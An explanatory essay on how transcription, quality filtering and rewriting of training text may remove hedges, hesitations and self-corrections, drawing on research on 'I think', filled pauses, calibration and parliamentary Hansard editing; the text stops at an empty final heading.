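# How transcript cleaning and quality filtering change the expression of doubt in language-model training text

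## Hedges, hesitations and the cleaning of training text

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build it by fitting it to a very large body of text, little of which is still in the form people first produced. Transcribers or speech-recognition software turn recordings into writing and tidy the result. Other software scores web pages and discards most of them, and some developers use language models to rewrite pages before training. People show how sure they are with phrases such as "I think" and "probably" and, in speech, with pauses and corrections. Cleaning may remove some of these signals, and a model fitted to the remaining text may then sound, or be, more confident than the people it learned from. The effect differs between transcription, filtering and rewriting because each removes different things.

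### Words that express doubt

Epistemic stance is the degree of certainty a speaker or writer expresses about a claim, and the grounds they give for it. "The shop shuts at six, I saw the sign" and "The shop probably shuts at six" make the same claim with different stances. An epistemic marker is any word or phrase that expresses stance. A hedge is a marker that weakens commitment to a claim, like "might" in "You might have misunderstood this paragraph". A booster strengthens commitment, as in "I am sure that you misunderstood this paragraph". The last two examples come from Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues' (2025) survey of how people and language models communicate uncertainty, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*. Like some other papers, it calls boosters "strengtheners".

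People hedge for reasons other than doubt. According to research reviewed by Ulmer and colleagues, they hedge more when they address a manager, a teacher or a parent, and when a mistake would have serious consequences. Dixon and Foster (1997), in *Gender and Hedging*, report the linguist Holmes's argument that women's hedges express warmth towards the listener rather than tentativeness. Even a sincere hedge is vague about how much doubt the speaker has. In studies of the word "possible", speakers and listeners attached it to probabilities from 17% to 89%, averaging 42%.

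"I think" can express doubt, politeness or almost nothing. Simon-VandenBergen (2000), in *The functions of I think in political discourse*, found that it can show a tentative attitude or authoritative deliberation, depending on context. O'Grady (2017), in *"I think" in political speech*, counted the different uses in the three televised debates between party leaders before the 2010 British general election. O'Grady read in context each of the 254 cases where "I think", or a variant such as "I don't think", opened a clause, checking, among other things, whether "probably" could replace it.

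The speaker stressed neither word of "I think" in 135 of the 254 cases. Of these, 47.9% expressed strong commitment, as in David Cameron's "I think it would be a really big step forward", and another 25% introduced a proposal about what somebody should do. Only 21.4% expressed real uncertainty, as when Nick Clegg was unsure which town a questioner came from, and 5.7% filled time while the speaker searched for words. The uncertain share rose to 36.4% when the speaker stressed part of the phrase but ran it together with what followed. Even a verbatim transcript loses the stress, which is a cue to the meaning. Party leaders in a debate have reasons to sound committed, so these percentages will not carry over to ordinary conversation, but they are enough to rule out counting every "I think" as an expression of doubt.

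Researchers who measure stance over millions of words have to count anyway, usually from a list. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, scored the explanations that models gave for moral verdicts:

$$\text{net stance} = \frac{\text{boosters} - \text{hedges}}{\text{words}} \times 100$$

The hedge list includes "might", "perhaps", "probably" and forms of "seem", and the booster list includes "clearly", "definitely" and "certainly". "Reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" were left out because a reading of 200 occurrences found no true hedges. The count has two acknowledged weaknesses. It treats a word with several meanings the same way each time, so "it may rain" and "you may go" would score alike, and it only partly catches longer constructions such as "I'm not entirely sure, but".

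### Interruptions in speech

A disfluency is an interruption in the flow of speech. *Automatic Disfluency Detection from Untranscribed Speech* (Romana, Koishida and Mower Provost, 2023) sorts disfluencies into five classes. The best known is the filled pause, a hesitation sound such as "um" or "uh" ("And um I think one thing"). The others are the partial word ("H- how do you feel about that?"), the repetition ("with my with my grandmother"), the revision, where the speaker corrects what they have just said ("we were I was fortunate"), and the restart, where the speaker abandons a sentence and begins another ("If you how long do you want to stay?").

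People often interrupt themselves in unprepared talk. Shriberg's *Phonetic Consequences of Speech Disfluency* reports 5 to 10 disfluencies per hundred words in natural conversation, and fewer than one in constrained dialogue with a computer. Corpus studies cited by Nakatani and Hirschberg (1994) found self-corrections in about a tenth of spontaneous utterances.

Most disfluencies have the same three parts. The first is the reparandum, the stretch of speech that the speaker will replace. The second is an editing phase, which may be empty, silent, or filled with words such as "um" or "I mean". The third is the repair, where fluent speech resumes. Shriberg notes that deleting the reparandum and the editing phase leaves a fluent sentence.

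Some self-corrections have more to do with doubt than others. Levelt (1984), in *Spontaneous Self-Repairs in Speech*, collected 959 of them from 53 people who were describing patterns of coloured dots. About 40% repaired an error, mostly a wrong word: "right of pink is a black, er a blue point". Another 30% replaced something true but unsuitable. One speaker was sure of the facts but changed "the yellow disc" to "a yellow disc" because the listener had not yet heard of any such disc. A further 25% were bare hesitations with no visible cause. Speakers used words that explicitly reject what came before, such as "no" and "sorry", much more often when repairing errors than when improving the wording.

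### One utterance in three versions

A transcriber can write a verbatim transcript of disfluent speech, which keeps everything the speaker said, or an intended transcript, which keeps only the fluent words the transcriber thinks the speaker meant. An editor may go further and cut the sentence down to its claim. The invented utterance below shows the effect of each choice.

| Version | Text | Lost since the version above |
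|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | "I, um, I think it was 1987, no, sorry, 1989, but I'm not certain." | |
| Intended | "I think it was 1989, but I'm not certain." | The hesitation at the start; the rejected date and the words rejecting it |
| Heavily edited | "It was 1989." | Both hedges |

The verbatim version contains two disfluencies. In one, the first "I" is the reparandum, "um" is the editing phase and the second "I" is the repair. In the other, "1987" is the reparandum, "no, sorry" is the editing phase and "1989" is the repair. Deleting the reparanda and editing phases removes five of the fourteen words and leaves exactly the intended version.

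A reader of that version can no longer tell that the speaker paused before answering or first thought of a different year. Experiments are needed to show whether listeners are right to hear doubt in such a pause. The rejected year is clearer evidence of doubt, since it shows that the speaker considered two dates. "I think" and "I'm not certain" both survive because neither interrupts the sentence. The rule for deleting disfluencies therefore removes a hedge only when it falls inside a stretch that the speaker abandons, as in "It was maybe, it was 1989" (also invented).

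The heavily edited version reflects a different kind of decision, because no rule about fluency calls for deleting "I think". An editor deletes it because it looks like padding, and O'Grady's figures suggest that it sometimes is. In this utterance it expresses doubt, since the speaker goes on to say "I'm not certain", and the edit turns a guarded recollection into a statement of fact.

The example also shows a limit of counting words. All three versions have a net stance of zero under the word lists of van Nuenen and Sachdeva, which include "uncertain" and "certainly" but neither "I think" nor "not certain". They built the lists for a different kind of text and excluded passages under twenty words, but a study that used such a list on transcripts could miss the loss entirely.

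### From recording or web page to training text

A person or a speech-recognition system turns recorded speech into a transcript, which may go straight into a training collection or first appear on a website. A developer's software downloads web pages in bulk, extracts the main text and runs it through a series of checks. Along these routes, three operations can change how much doubt the final text expresses. Editing within a sentence removes some words and keeps the rest. A quality filter keeps or discards whole documents according to rules or a score, and leaves the sentences in the surviving documents unchanged, including their hedges. Rewriting uses a language model to produce a new version of a document, which can remove hedges, keep them or add some that the author never wrote.

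Dropping documents can still change the overall amount of hedging, because hedges are more common in some registers than in others. A register is a kind of text defined by its situation of use, such as an interview, a forum thread or an encyclopedia article. Ulmer and colleagues found that the frequency of epistemic markers and percentages varied with the source of the text. Among the percentages, "100" was especially frequent in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people declaring absolute certainty, while "50" was much more frequent in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. Preparation makes a difference even within one event. The prepared opening statements in the British debates made up 3.45% of the talk that O'Grady analysed but contained only 0.8% of the cases of "I think". A filter that favoured prepared text over unscripted talk would therefore tend to make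 "I think" less frequent, even though it edited no sentences.

### Pretraining, post-training and two kinds of confidence

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Over many repetitions, the model learns to reproduce the regularities of its training text, including how often "probably" appears. Post-training later uses example answers, human preferences or rewards to shape how the model responds to people.

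A trained model's confidence can mean either the probabilities it computes or its verbalized confidence, which is the certainty expressed in its output, in words or numbers. Suppose a model is asked for a date, computes a probability of 0.55 for "1989" and 0.30 for "1987", and prints "It was 1989." The reader never sees the probabilities, and the printed sentence expresses no doubt. If the model had printed "It was probably 1989", its verbalized confidence would have been lower, but its computed probabilities could have been the same.

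Calibration is the agreement between confidence, stated or computed, and how often the answers are right. If a well-calibrated model gives many answers at a confidence of 0.45, then about 45 in every hundred of them are correct. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort *N* answers by confidence into *M* bins of equal width, compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight proportional to the number of answers in it:

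$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are right and conf is their average confidence. Take 100 answers and two bins, one for confidence up to 0.5 and one for anything higher. The lower bin holds 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.40, and 18 are right, an accuracy of 0.45. The upper bin holds 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.90, and 45 are right, an accuracy of 0.75. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.15, so

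$$\text{ECE} = 0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.11$$

The ECE formula ignores the direction of each gap. The model in the example is slightly too cautious in the lower bin and clearly overconfident in the upper one. Overall, its average confidence is 0.70 and its accuracy is 0.63, an excess of 0.07. Showing that cleaning makes models overconfident would require evidence that it increases this excess, not just a rise in ECE.

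Researchers must turn hedges into numbers before they can calibrate them. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that each of 560 expressions suggested, and fitted a probability distribution to the answers. They then compared four measures of a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions: the computed probabilities of the answer letters, how often the model gave the same answer over repeated attempts, the wording of its hedges, and a number it stated. The computed probabilities were the best calibrated, and the stated numbers were the worst.

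Instruction tuning, a form of post-training on example requests and answers, worsened the calibration of computed probabilities and repeated attempts but improved that of hedges and stated numbers. A model sounding more confident is therefore weak evidence that its computed probabilities have risen, and vice versa.

### The chain from cleaning to confidence

Cleaning can raise a model's confidence only if the removed items expressed doubt, cleaning removed enough of them, and models learn from the text that remains.

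Hesitations and hedges may not always express doubt. If most filled pauses, such as "um", reflect only the effort of planning a sentence, removing them from a transcript loses little information about how sure the speaker was. Removing "I think" also loses little when the speaker says it only to be polite.

Removing hedged sentences makes hedging less frequent in the training text only if it lowers their share of the total. If 100 of 1,000 sentences are hedged, a filter that keeps half of each kind leaves 50 hedged sentences out of 500, which is still 10%. A filter that keeps 30 of the hedged sentences and 470 of the others lowers the share to 6%. For losses in transcription, the effect also depends on how much of the collection is transcribed speech. If that is only a small part, removing every "um" from it would hardly change the collection as a whole.

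The link about learning is the least direct. It may hold for a model's wording but not for the probabilities it computes. If three pages date an event to 1989 and a fourth dates it to 1987, all without hedging, a model can still learn to divide its probability between the two years. Cleaning can also improve accuracy. Deleting "1987, no, sorry" from the invented utterance removes a wrong date from the training text, and a model that becomes surer of 1989 for that reason is better informed rather than overconfident.

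Post-training can also strengthen or undo what a model picked up in pretraining. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. They trace such overconfidence to pretraining text, to the example answers used in instruction tuning and to human preference data that penalise hedged replies. Any of these could lead a chatbot to make unhedged errors, so the errors alone do not show that cleaning caused them.

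## Whether hesitations signal doubt

To test whether people say "um" more often when they are unsure, psychologists need a measure of doubt that is independent of the speech. Several have used a procedure that Hart introduced in 1965. Participants first answer factual questions aloud. They then rate, for each question, how sure they are that they would recognise the right answer in a multiple-choice test. This rating is known as the feeling of knowing. Finally, they take the test.

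### Hesitation and the speaker's own rating

Smith and Clark (1993) asked 25 students 40 questions each in one-to-one conversations. One student, asked which sport the Stanley Cup belongs to, was silent for 1.4 seconds, said "um", was silent for another second, and then said "hockey" (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002, *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*). The right answers were single words, so the students had no sentence to plan, and a delay mostly reflected the search for the answer. They answered an average of 2.23 seconds after the question when they used no filled pause, 2.65 seconds when they said "uh", and 8.83 seconds when they said "um".

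*How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech* (Krahmer and Swerts, 2005) reports that filled pauses, long delays, rising intonation and hedges such as "I guess" were all associated with uncertainty. In the study, 20 adults each answered 40 questions in Dutch and rated their own knowledge of the answers. The experimenter sat behind a screen so that no facial expression could reveal whether an answer was right. Annotators who did not know the ratings then marked the 800 responses for three audible cues and three visible ones, such as eyebrow movements. On a scale from 0 to 1, the speakers' ratings averaged 0.94 for right answers, 0.70 for wrong answers and 0.43 for non-answers such as "I don't know", so the ratings were a fair guide to what people knew.

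The table gives the average rating for responses with and without each audible cue.

| Cue | Answers with it | Answers without it | Non-answers with it | Non-answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled pause | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Delay | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| High final intonation | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Speakers were less sure of answers they introduced with a filled pause, but still fairly sure, with an average rating of 0.81, well above the average for wrong answers. A transcriber who deletes the "um" therefore makes the answer sound only a little firmer than it was. Counting all six cues together gives only a moderately better guide, since the number of cues in an answer had a correlation of −0.41 with the rating, which corresponds to about 17% of the variation.

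The pattern reverses for non-answers. People who are sure they do not know something have no reason to keep searching their memory and can say so at once, while people who feel the name is on the tip of their tongue hesitate first. These figures are less reliable, because only nine speakers gave non-answers both with and without a filled pause. With answers and non-answers alike, the hesitation makes the speaker sound less sure of the reply, whether it is "hockey" or "I don't know". Deleting the hesitation makes both replies sound more final, but it makes the speaker sound more confident of knowing the answer only when the reply is "hockey".

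### What listeners infer

Listeners also respond to hesitation. Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, repeated Smith and Clark's study and then played the recorded responses to listeners, who judged whether the speaker knew the answer. Listeners rated speakers as less likely to know the answer when an answer had rising intonation or came after a longer delay, but as more likely to know it when a non-answer came after a longer delay.

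Natural recordings mix these cues, so Brennan and Williams also edited some responses electronically. Listeners rated answers higher when they came after one second than after five, but rated non-answers higher after the longer delay. Compared with silent pauses, filled pauses lowered the ratings of answers and raised those of non-answers. Listeners therefore responded to the length of the pause and also to the filler sound, which is the part of the signal that a transcriber can write down.

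Krahmer and Swerts measured how well people's judgements of a speaker's certainty match the speaker's own. Twenty adults watched 30 clips of other adults answering questions and rated how certain each speaker was. Their ratings averaged 0.79 for speakers who had felt sure and 0.32 for speakers who had not. The gap is large partly because the clips came from the extremes of each speaker's own ratings, and partly because the judges could see faces. People are presumably less accurate in ordinary listening, where they have fewer cues and more speakers are only moderately certain.

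The effect extends beyond quiz questions. In *Assessing others' knowledge through their speech disfluencies and gestures*, participants watched people give directions and rated fluent speakers as more knowledgeable than disfluent ones. The speakers' gestures made no significant difference. In *The impact of speech disfluencies on the believability and recall of sentences*, disfluencies affected whether people judged a sentence to be true, apparently because people were reasoning about the speaker's certainty and not because disfluent sentences are harder to process.

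### Words or by-products

Clark and Fox Tree argue that "uh" and "um" are English words, like "oh" and "well". They say speakers use "uh" to announce a short delay and "um" to announce a long one. Their main evidence is a collection of British conversations of 170,000 words, recorded between 1961 and 1976, with 3,904 filled pauses. A further delay followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" 29%.

On this account, a speaker who says "uh" or "um" announces a delay, and the listener works out the reason from the situation. Neither word itself means "I am unsure." Clark and Fox Tree collected sixteen interpretations from earlier research, including doubt, politeness, a wish to keep talking and a wish for somebody else to take over. In a quiz, the obvious reason for a delay is trouble remembering the answer, but in conversation the speaker may just as well be having trouble choosing a tactful phrase.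 "Um" is therefore most likely to indicate doubt about a fact in settings like the question-answering experiments, and their figures probably overstate how often it does so elsewhere.

The opposing view is that filled pauses are by-products of difficulty in planning speech. Levelt wrote in 1989 that "uh" shows that the speaker has just run into trouble, but otherwise "doesn't seem to mean anything". Clark and Fox Tree reply that speakers have too much control over filled pauses for this to be right. Lecturers at Columbia University produced 5.18 filled pauses a minute in interviews but only 3.23 a minute in lectures, although they paused more when lecturing. Recordings of US presidents' inaugural speeches from 1940 to 1996 contain none. These findings are good evidence that people can suppress filled pauses, but weaker evidence that filled pauses are words, since people can also suppress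 involuntary behaviour such as yawning.

Evidence from listeners favours the word view more directly. In *The role of fillers in listener attributions for speaker disfluency*, listeners used a mouse to select the image a speaker was describing. Their expectation that the speaker would mention something new was stronger after "um" than after a noise put in its place. Krahmer and Swerts's results with seven- and eight-year-olds also fit the word view. These children sometimes searched their memories for more than half a minute. Delay went with low ratings, as in adults, but filled pauses did not reliably do so. If a long search produced "um" automatically, the children should have shown the adult pattern. They may still have been learning the convention.

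On the other side, Finlayson and Corley (2012), in *Disfluency in dialogue*, reasoned that if disfluencies are signals to listeners, speakers should produce more of them when somebody is listening. Their participants described images either alone or in dialogue. In dialogue, they adopted names already in use, so they were taking the conversation into account, but they were no more disfluent than when alone, and the mix of disfluencies stayed the same. Krahmer and Swerts mention a Dutch radio quiz whose contestants had to talk without saying "uh". Most found it difficult and did not notice when they failed, which suggests that the habit is partly automatic. Brennan and Williams found no support for a difference in meaning between "um" and "uh".

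Critics have also objected to how the delays were measured. Language Log's *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?* quotes researchers who used acoustic software, whereas Clark and Fox Tree had relied on trained coders' judgements of length. The post still defends the core idea that filled pauses belong to the linguistic system. The most plausible reading of this evidence is that speakers produce many filled pauses without deciding to, and that listeners have learned to interpret them.

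On either view, deleting "um" from a transcript removes information about doubt. If "um" is a word, the transcript leaves out something the speaker said, and the reader can no longer ask why the speaker needed time. If it is a by-product, deleting it leaves the message intact but discards evidence about the speaker's state of mind, much as typing up a letter discards shaky handwriting. Speakers' control over filled pauses also makes a fluent lecture or speech poor evidence that the speaker was certain, even before anybody edits the transcript.

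### What disappears with a self-correction

The question-answering experiments provide little evidence about self-corrections, because Krahmer and Swerts did not annotate them and one-word answers leave little to correct. Nicholson, Eberhard and Scheutz found that self-corrections in a joint task arose from difficulty, whereas filled pauses served an interpersonal role. A speaker can have difficulty without being in doubt, so how much doubt is lost when cleaning removes a self-correction depends on which words the speaker abandoned.

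Deleting a repetition leaves the reader with all of the speaker's wording. But deleting a revision removes the speaker's first version, and deleting a restart removes what the speaker had begun to say.

Even a revision that changes a fact may not signal doubt. Clark and Fox Tree quote a radio announcer who gave the temperature as seventy-two degrees Celsius, apologised and changed it to seventeen. The announcer had misspoken and presumably knew the right figure. The invented speaker in the previous section, who said 1987 and then 1989, was choosing between two dates from memory. A rule that deletes abandoned words would remove the first number in both cases, whether or not the speaker was in doubt.

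Some revisions express doubt in words that no list of hedges would include. In one of the British conversations, an academic began to report that a colleague "said something about" a matter, then switched to "he felt it would be a good thing". In the fluent version that Clark and Fox Tree give for comparison, the colleague said that he felt it would be a good thing. The abandoned phrase suggests that the academic remembered the gist of the remark but not its wording, and removing it makes a loose recollection read like a definite report.

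Ginzburg, Fernández and Schlangen's formal theory of dialogue relates self-corrections to clarification requests, the questions people ask when they have not understood each other. It also allows for speakers who ask themselves questions mid-sentence. A transcript that keeps only the final wording includes the answer to such a question but omits the evidence that the speaker had to ask it.

### What survives in a transcript

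Deleting disfluencies from a transcript can make predictions based on it less accurate. In an earlier study that Romana and colleagues describe, disfluencies helped to predict how people with Parkinson's disease scored on a screening test for cognitive impairment. When the researchers switched from manual to automatic transcripts, the speech recogniser deleted disfluencies, and these errors carried over into the predictions. McGuire (2025) notes in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* that developers often design speech recognition to omit disfluencies to make transcripts more readable.

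Differences between speakers would make it harder to predict confidence from a transcript. Among 65 speakers in the British conversations, Clark and Fox Tree found rates from 1.2 to 88.5 filled pauses per thousand words. One "um" from the most fluent speaker may therefore be stronger evidence of doubt than twenty from the least fluent. The laboratory studies avoid this problem by comparing responses from the same speaker, but a short transcript of an unfamiliar speaker gives a model no such baseline.

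If a speaker also hedges in words, the transcript can still show doubt after the hesitations are deleted. One man in the same recordings, unsure of a rate of pay, hesitated at length and then said "I ought to know this, I think it's about one fifty an hour". His doubt is clear even without the filled pauses. The student who said "um" and then "hockey" offered no hedge, so deleting the "um" leaves only "hockey".

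Even a verbatim transcript of that reply would normally omit the 2.4 seconds of silence around the "um". In the Dutch study, delay separated the surer answers from the less sure ones by 0.18 on the rating scale, compared with 0.12 for filled pauses, so ordinary transcription drops the stronger cue. It also drops intonation. In the believability experiments, fluent sentences that ended with a rising pitch affected judgements of truth in much the same way as disfluencies did. Unless the transcriber adds a question mark, such a sentence looks the same on the page as one spoken confidently.

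## What human transcribers leave out

Whether a transcriber keeps "um", "I think" or a date that the speaker then corrects depends mainly on the rules for the job. Linguists have studied those rules closely in parliaments, which publish both recordings and edited written records of the same speeches. The written records sometimes become training text. The best-studied case is Hansard, the official record of debates in the British Parliament.

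### What the rules allow

Hansard's website describes it as a "substantially verbatim" report, "with repetitions and obvious mistakes removed". Alexander (2023), in *Speech in the British Hansard*, traces the rule to an 1893 parliamentary committee, which wanted a report that omitted redundancies but "leaves out nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech". The Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *Hansard Publications and Guidelines for Corrections by Members* (2024) quotes the same definition.

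Under the definition, a reporter may cut "I think" as a redundancy if it is padding, but must keep it if it expresses doubt, because it then adds to the meaning. When speakers correct themselves, the words they reject usually count as an obvious mistake, so the reporter can delete them even if they were the only sign that the speaker was unsure.

People sometimes argue about whether a cut changed the meaning. *Unfit for Hansard?* (Feldman, 2025) describes a case from 1966 in which the Chancellor of the Exchequer struck out words that farmers might have taken as a slur. The reporters accepted the change, but the Speaker, who presides over the House of Commons, had the words restored. In 1998 another Speaker found that leaving words out of the record of a speech by Tony Blair had not changed his meaning. Both disputes were about politically sensitive edits, and a missing "probably" is much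 less likely to prompt a complaint.

The Parliament of Australia has separate rules for transcribing debates and committee hearings. Its *Hansard Mission Statement* asks for a readable account of debates, with small changes to clarify confusing passages and a stricter approach to politically sensitive subjects. Committee witnesses should "by and large, be given their exact words", even when these are confusing or ungrammatical. Careful transcription is probably more useful for witnesses, because they spend much of their time answering questions, as people did in the quiz experiments. Their hesitations are therefore probably better evidence of doubt than those of a politician giving a speech.

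Commercial transcription companies often let customers choose between "full verbatim", which keeps disfluencies, and "clean verbatim", which drops them. Clean verbatim also commonly drops phrases such as "you know" when they add nothing. "Kind of" is harder to classify. In the invented sentence "I kind of, I called the engineer", it is only filler. In "The valve was kind of loose", it is a hedge, and deleting it turns a slight fault into a definite one. Transcribers who follow a style guide that lists "kind of" as removable filler, without this distinction, will delete some hedges.

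### Counting the differences

Mollin's often-cited *The Hansard hazard* (2007) compared Hansard with unofficial transcripts of the same speech. According to Bonsignori and Filmer's *Formulaic Forms of Address as (Im)politeness Markers in Prime Minister's Questions* (2023), Mollin found 18% fewer words in Hansard and judged it "not linguistically accurate".

In their own comparison, Bonsignori and Filmer found a much smaller gap. They took the Hansard text of 79 sessions of Prime Minister's Questions, at which members of Parliament question the prime minister, and corrected it against video so that it contained only the words spoken. Margaret Thatcher's exchanges with Neil Kinnock, then leader of the opposition, came to 15,327 words as spoken and 14,763 in Hansard, or 3.7% fewer. Theresa May's exchanges with Jeremy Corbyn came to 60,889 words as spoken and 59,225 in Hansard, or 2.7% fewer.

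Party leaders prepare much of what they say at these sessions, which may explain part of the difference from Mollin's figure. Comparing word totals also understates how much was deleted, because Hansard reporters add words when they write out "it's" as "it is" and insert the names of members whom a speaker identified only by constituency. Neither study's percentage measures how much doubt was lost, since a missing form of address counts as much as a missing "perhaps".

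Alexander lists features that Mollin and an earlier researcher, Slembrouck, found missing from Hansard, including repetitions, hesitations, contractions, the "going to" future and, often, intensifying adverbs. *Written representation of spoken interaction in the official parliamentary transcripts* (Voutilainen, 2023) cites Mollin for replacements such as "must" for "have to" and "ensure" for "make sure". These make a speech more formal but hardly affect how sure the speaker sounds.

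The table shows other changes that Alexander and Bonsignori and Filmer report. The last column is inferred from the wording, except in the "going to" row.

| Spoken | In Hansard | Likely effect on how sure the speaker sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Filled pauses, false starts, stutters | Nothing | Surer, if the speaker hesitated out of doubt |
| "I think", "I believe" | Often nothing, if the reporter judges the phrase redundant | Surer, if the reporter judged wrongly |
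| "Actually" or "really" as an aside | Often nothing | Less emphatic |
| "It's going to happen" | "It will happen" | Surer, according to Mollin |
| "Doesn't the Prime Minister …?" | "Does the Prime Minister …?" | Less sure what the answer will be |
| "Could the Prime Minister enlighten us …?" | "Will the Prime Minister enlighten us …?" | No different, but less polite |

These changes do not all make speakers sound more certain. Reporters delete boosters as well as hedges, so a speech could end up sounding more certain, less certain or about the same. Kinnock's "Doesn't" showed that he expected the answer "yes", and the neutral "Does" removes that expectation. Mollin called "going to" less certain than "will", but this is debatable, since "It's going to rain" can sound at least as sure as "It will rain". Corbyn's "could" was a polite request, so a word list that treated "could" as a hedge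 would wrongly record a loss of doubt.

Cribb and Rochford (2018), in *The Transcription and Representation of Spoken Political Discourse*, also studied Prime Minister's Questions, examining wording, delivery and interruptions from other members. According to Coventry University's *More modern method needed to record parliamentary debate, research suggests* (2018), they found some imprecise transcriptions, frequent changes to words and grammar, and little record of delivery or interruptions. They accepted that Hansard "does what it purports to do" but wanted Parliament to make recordings easily accessible alongside the text. Readers could then check the speaker's silences and intonation.

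### When reporters delete "I think"

The most direct evidence about hedges comes from Alexander, who occasionally visited Hansard reporters over seven years to watch them work. The visits were informal and produced no counts. Reporters routinely removed hesitations, false starts, stutters and speech errors. They also commonly removed "I think" and "I believe", but only where the phrase added nothing to the sentence, and they were careful to keep hedges that expressed the speaker's perception. They could spend a fair amount of time on these decisions, often consulting colleagues.

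Reporters therefore delete a filled pause whatever its cause, but delete a hedge only after considering what it means. They are well placed to judge because they attend the debate and then work from the audio, where they can hear the stress and the pauses. O'Grady found that "I think" often expresses no real uncertainty, so a reporter with perfect judgement could delete many instances without losing any doubt. Those left in the record would be better evidence of doubt than "I think" is in raw speech. But when a reporter mistakenly deletes an "I think" that did express doubt, a guess becomes an assertion, and readers cannot tell that anything is missing.

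Alexander compares several reports of an 1840 speech by Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, about a conflict between the Ottoman sultan and the ruler of Egypt, known as the Pacha. In the *Mirror of Parliament*, which employed its own shorthand reporters, Palmerston says "my opinion is, that the Pacha is the aggressor". The *Morning Chronicle* has "it was the Pacha who was the aggressor". Hansard's publishers, who then compiled it largely from newspapers, copied the *Chronicle*'s version, so a record that looks official presents as fact what the *Mirror* presents as opinion. There is no recording to check, so the *Chronicle*'s reporter may have dropped the hedge, or the *Mirror*'s reporter may have added it.

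Editors of European Parliament transcripts also remove "I think" and "of course", according to a 2013 study by Cucchi that Voutilainen cites. Voutilainen calls both phrases hedges, but "of course" usually strengthens a claim. Here too, the cuts may have opposite effects, since removing "I think" can make a speaker sound more certain and removing "of course" can make them sound less so.

### Why editors remove self-corrections

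Voutilainen, who has edited the Finnish Parliament's record since 2010, compared it with video recordings of the debates. Voutilainen chose examples to illustrate the editors' rules and did not count how often each change occurs.

In three of Voutilainen's examples, editors of the official record removed false starts and kept hedges. One member, searching for the name of a benefit, broke off several times, said a word that Voutilainen translates as "employing benefits", and then corrected it to "unemployment benefits". Only the last version is in the record. Another member predicted that a usage rate would "probably" be lower than the year before. The editor tidied the sentence but kept "probably". A third speaker's "in my view" is also in the record.

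The parliament's editing manual justifies the cuts by their effect on readers. Self-corrections are common in speech and listeners may hardly notice them, but in print they stand out and can make the speaker seem insecure or incompetent. The editors want the text to be neither harder nor easier to follow than the speech was for somebody listening in the chamber. John Campbell, a parliamentary reporter who later became Lord Chancellor, made a similar argument in the nineteenth century. Alexander quotes him as saying that faults which pass almost unnoticed in a live speech would "offend and perplex us" on a printed page.

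If the editors are right about how readers react, even a verbatim transcript makes speakers seem less sure than they sounded. Their view rests on professional judgement, and Voutilainen's comparison did not test it. Brennan and Williams found that listeners respond to hesitation, so removing every trace of it makes speakers seem more sure than they sounded. Voutilainen accepts that edited text may make speakers seem more controlled or deliberate than they were.

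Finnish editors correct slips of the tongue but leave in mistakes that clearly come from wrong information, because the member is responsible for those. When a member said "air-conditioning change" instead of "climate change", which sound alike in Finnish, the editor corrected it. Voutilainen admits that with wrong figures and names it can be hard to tell which kind of mistake the member made.

The distinction does not help when members correct themselves, because the editor normally deletes the first version either way. The editor keeps it only if somebody in the chamber responded to it, since the response would make no sense without it.

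Fairness to speakers is another reason to edit. Some people say "um" far more often than others, and a verbatim record would make them look less sure than colleagues who know no more. The member who said "air-conditioning change" was apparently not a native speaker of Finnish, and people speaking a second language sometimes hesitate because they are searching for words. The Finnish office applies the same rules to every member for the sake of fairness. Verbatim text can also try readers' patience, and *Curating the Record of Free Speech in Parliament* (2023) raises the question of whether anyone wants to read every word of a speech that a member stumbled through.

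Bonsignori and Filmer object that repetitions, false starts and self-corrections carry important information about a speaker's stance, and that Hansard's changes substantially affect the nuance its defenders say it preserves. Alexander, also a linguist, found it "difficult to criticise any of the changes" and argues that linguists cannot expect a record made for other purposes to suit theirs. Bonsignori and Filmer cite another linguist, Shaw, for the view that Hansard's suitability depends entirely on the kind of analysis.

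Shaw's position fits the evidence best. Researchers can usually rely on the edited record for what members argued, but they need the recordings to judge how sure members sounded.

### Older records

Editing has become lighter over time. *Salient differences between Australian oral parliamentary discourse and its official written records* (2023) compared transcribed recordings from 1946 to 2015 with the matching pages of the Australian Hansard. The written version was more formal and had fewer traces of speakers planning what to say, but the gap narrowed over the period. According to Voutilainen, editors in Finland heavily rewrote speeches well into the 1980s. According to an account of the early practice, stenographers had to turn "lousy" speeches into exemplary ones and clarify confusing statements.

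Hansard, the British parliamentary record, changed more abruptly. Before 1909, it typically gave ministers' speeches in full and in the first person but condensed other members' speeches into the third person (Hiltunen, Räikkönen and Tyrkkö, 2020, *Investigating colloquialization in the British parliamentary record*). Alexander found that "I" was less than a third as frequent in the volumes from 1803 to 1891 as in the official report that began in 1909.

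A third-person summary can turn "I think" into "he thought" or omit it. A count of "I think" across two centuries of Hansard would probably rise sharply around 1909 even if politicians had not become less certain.

### Beyond parliament

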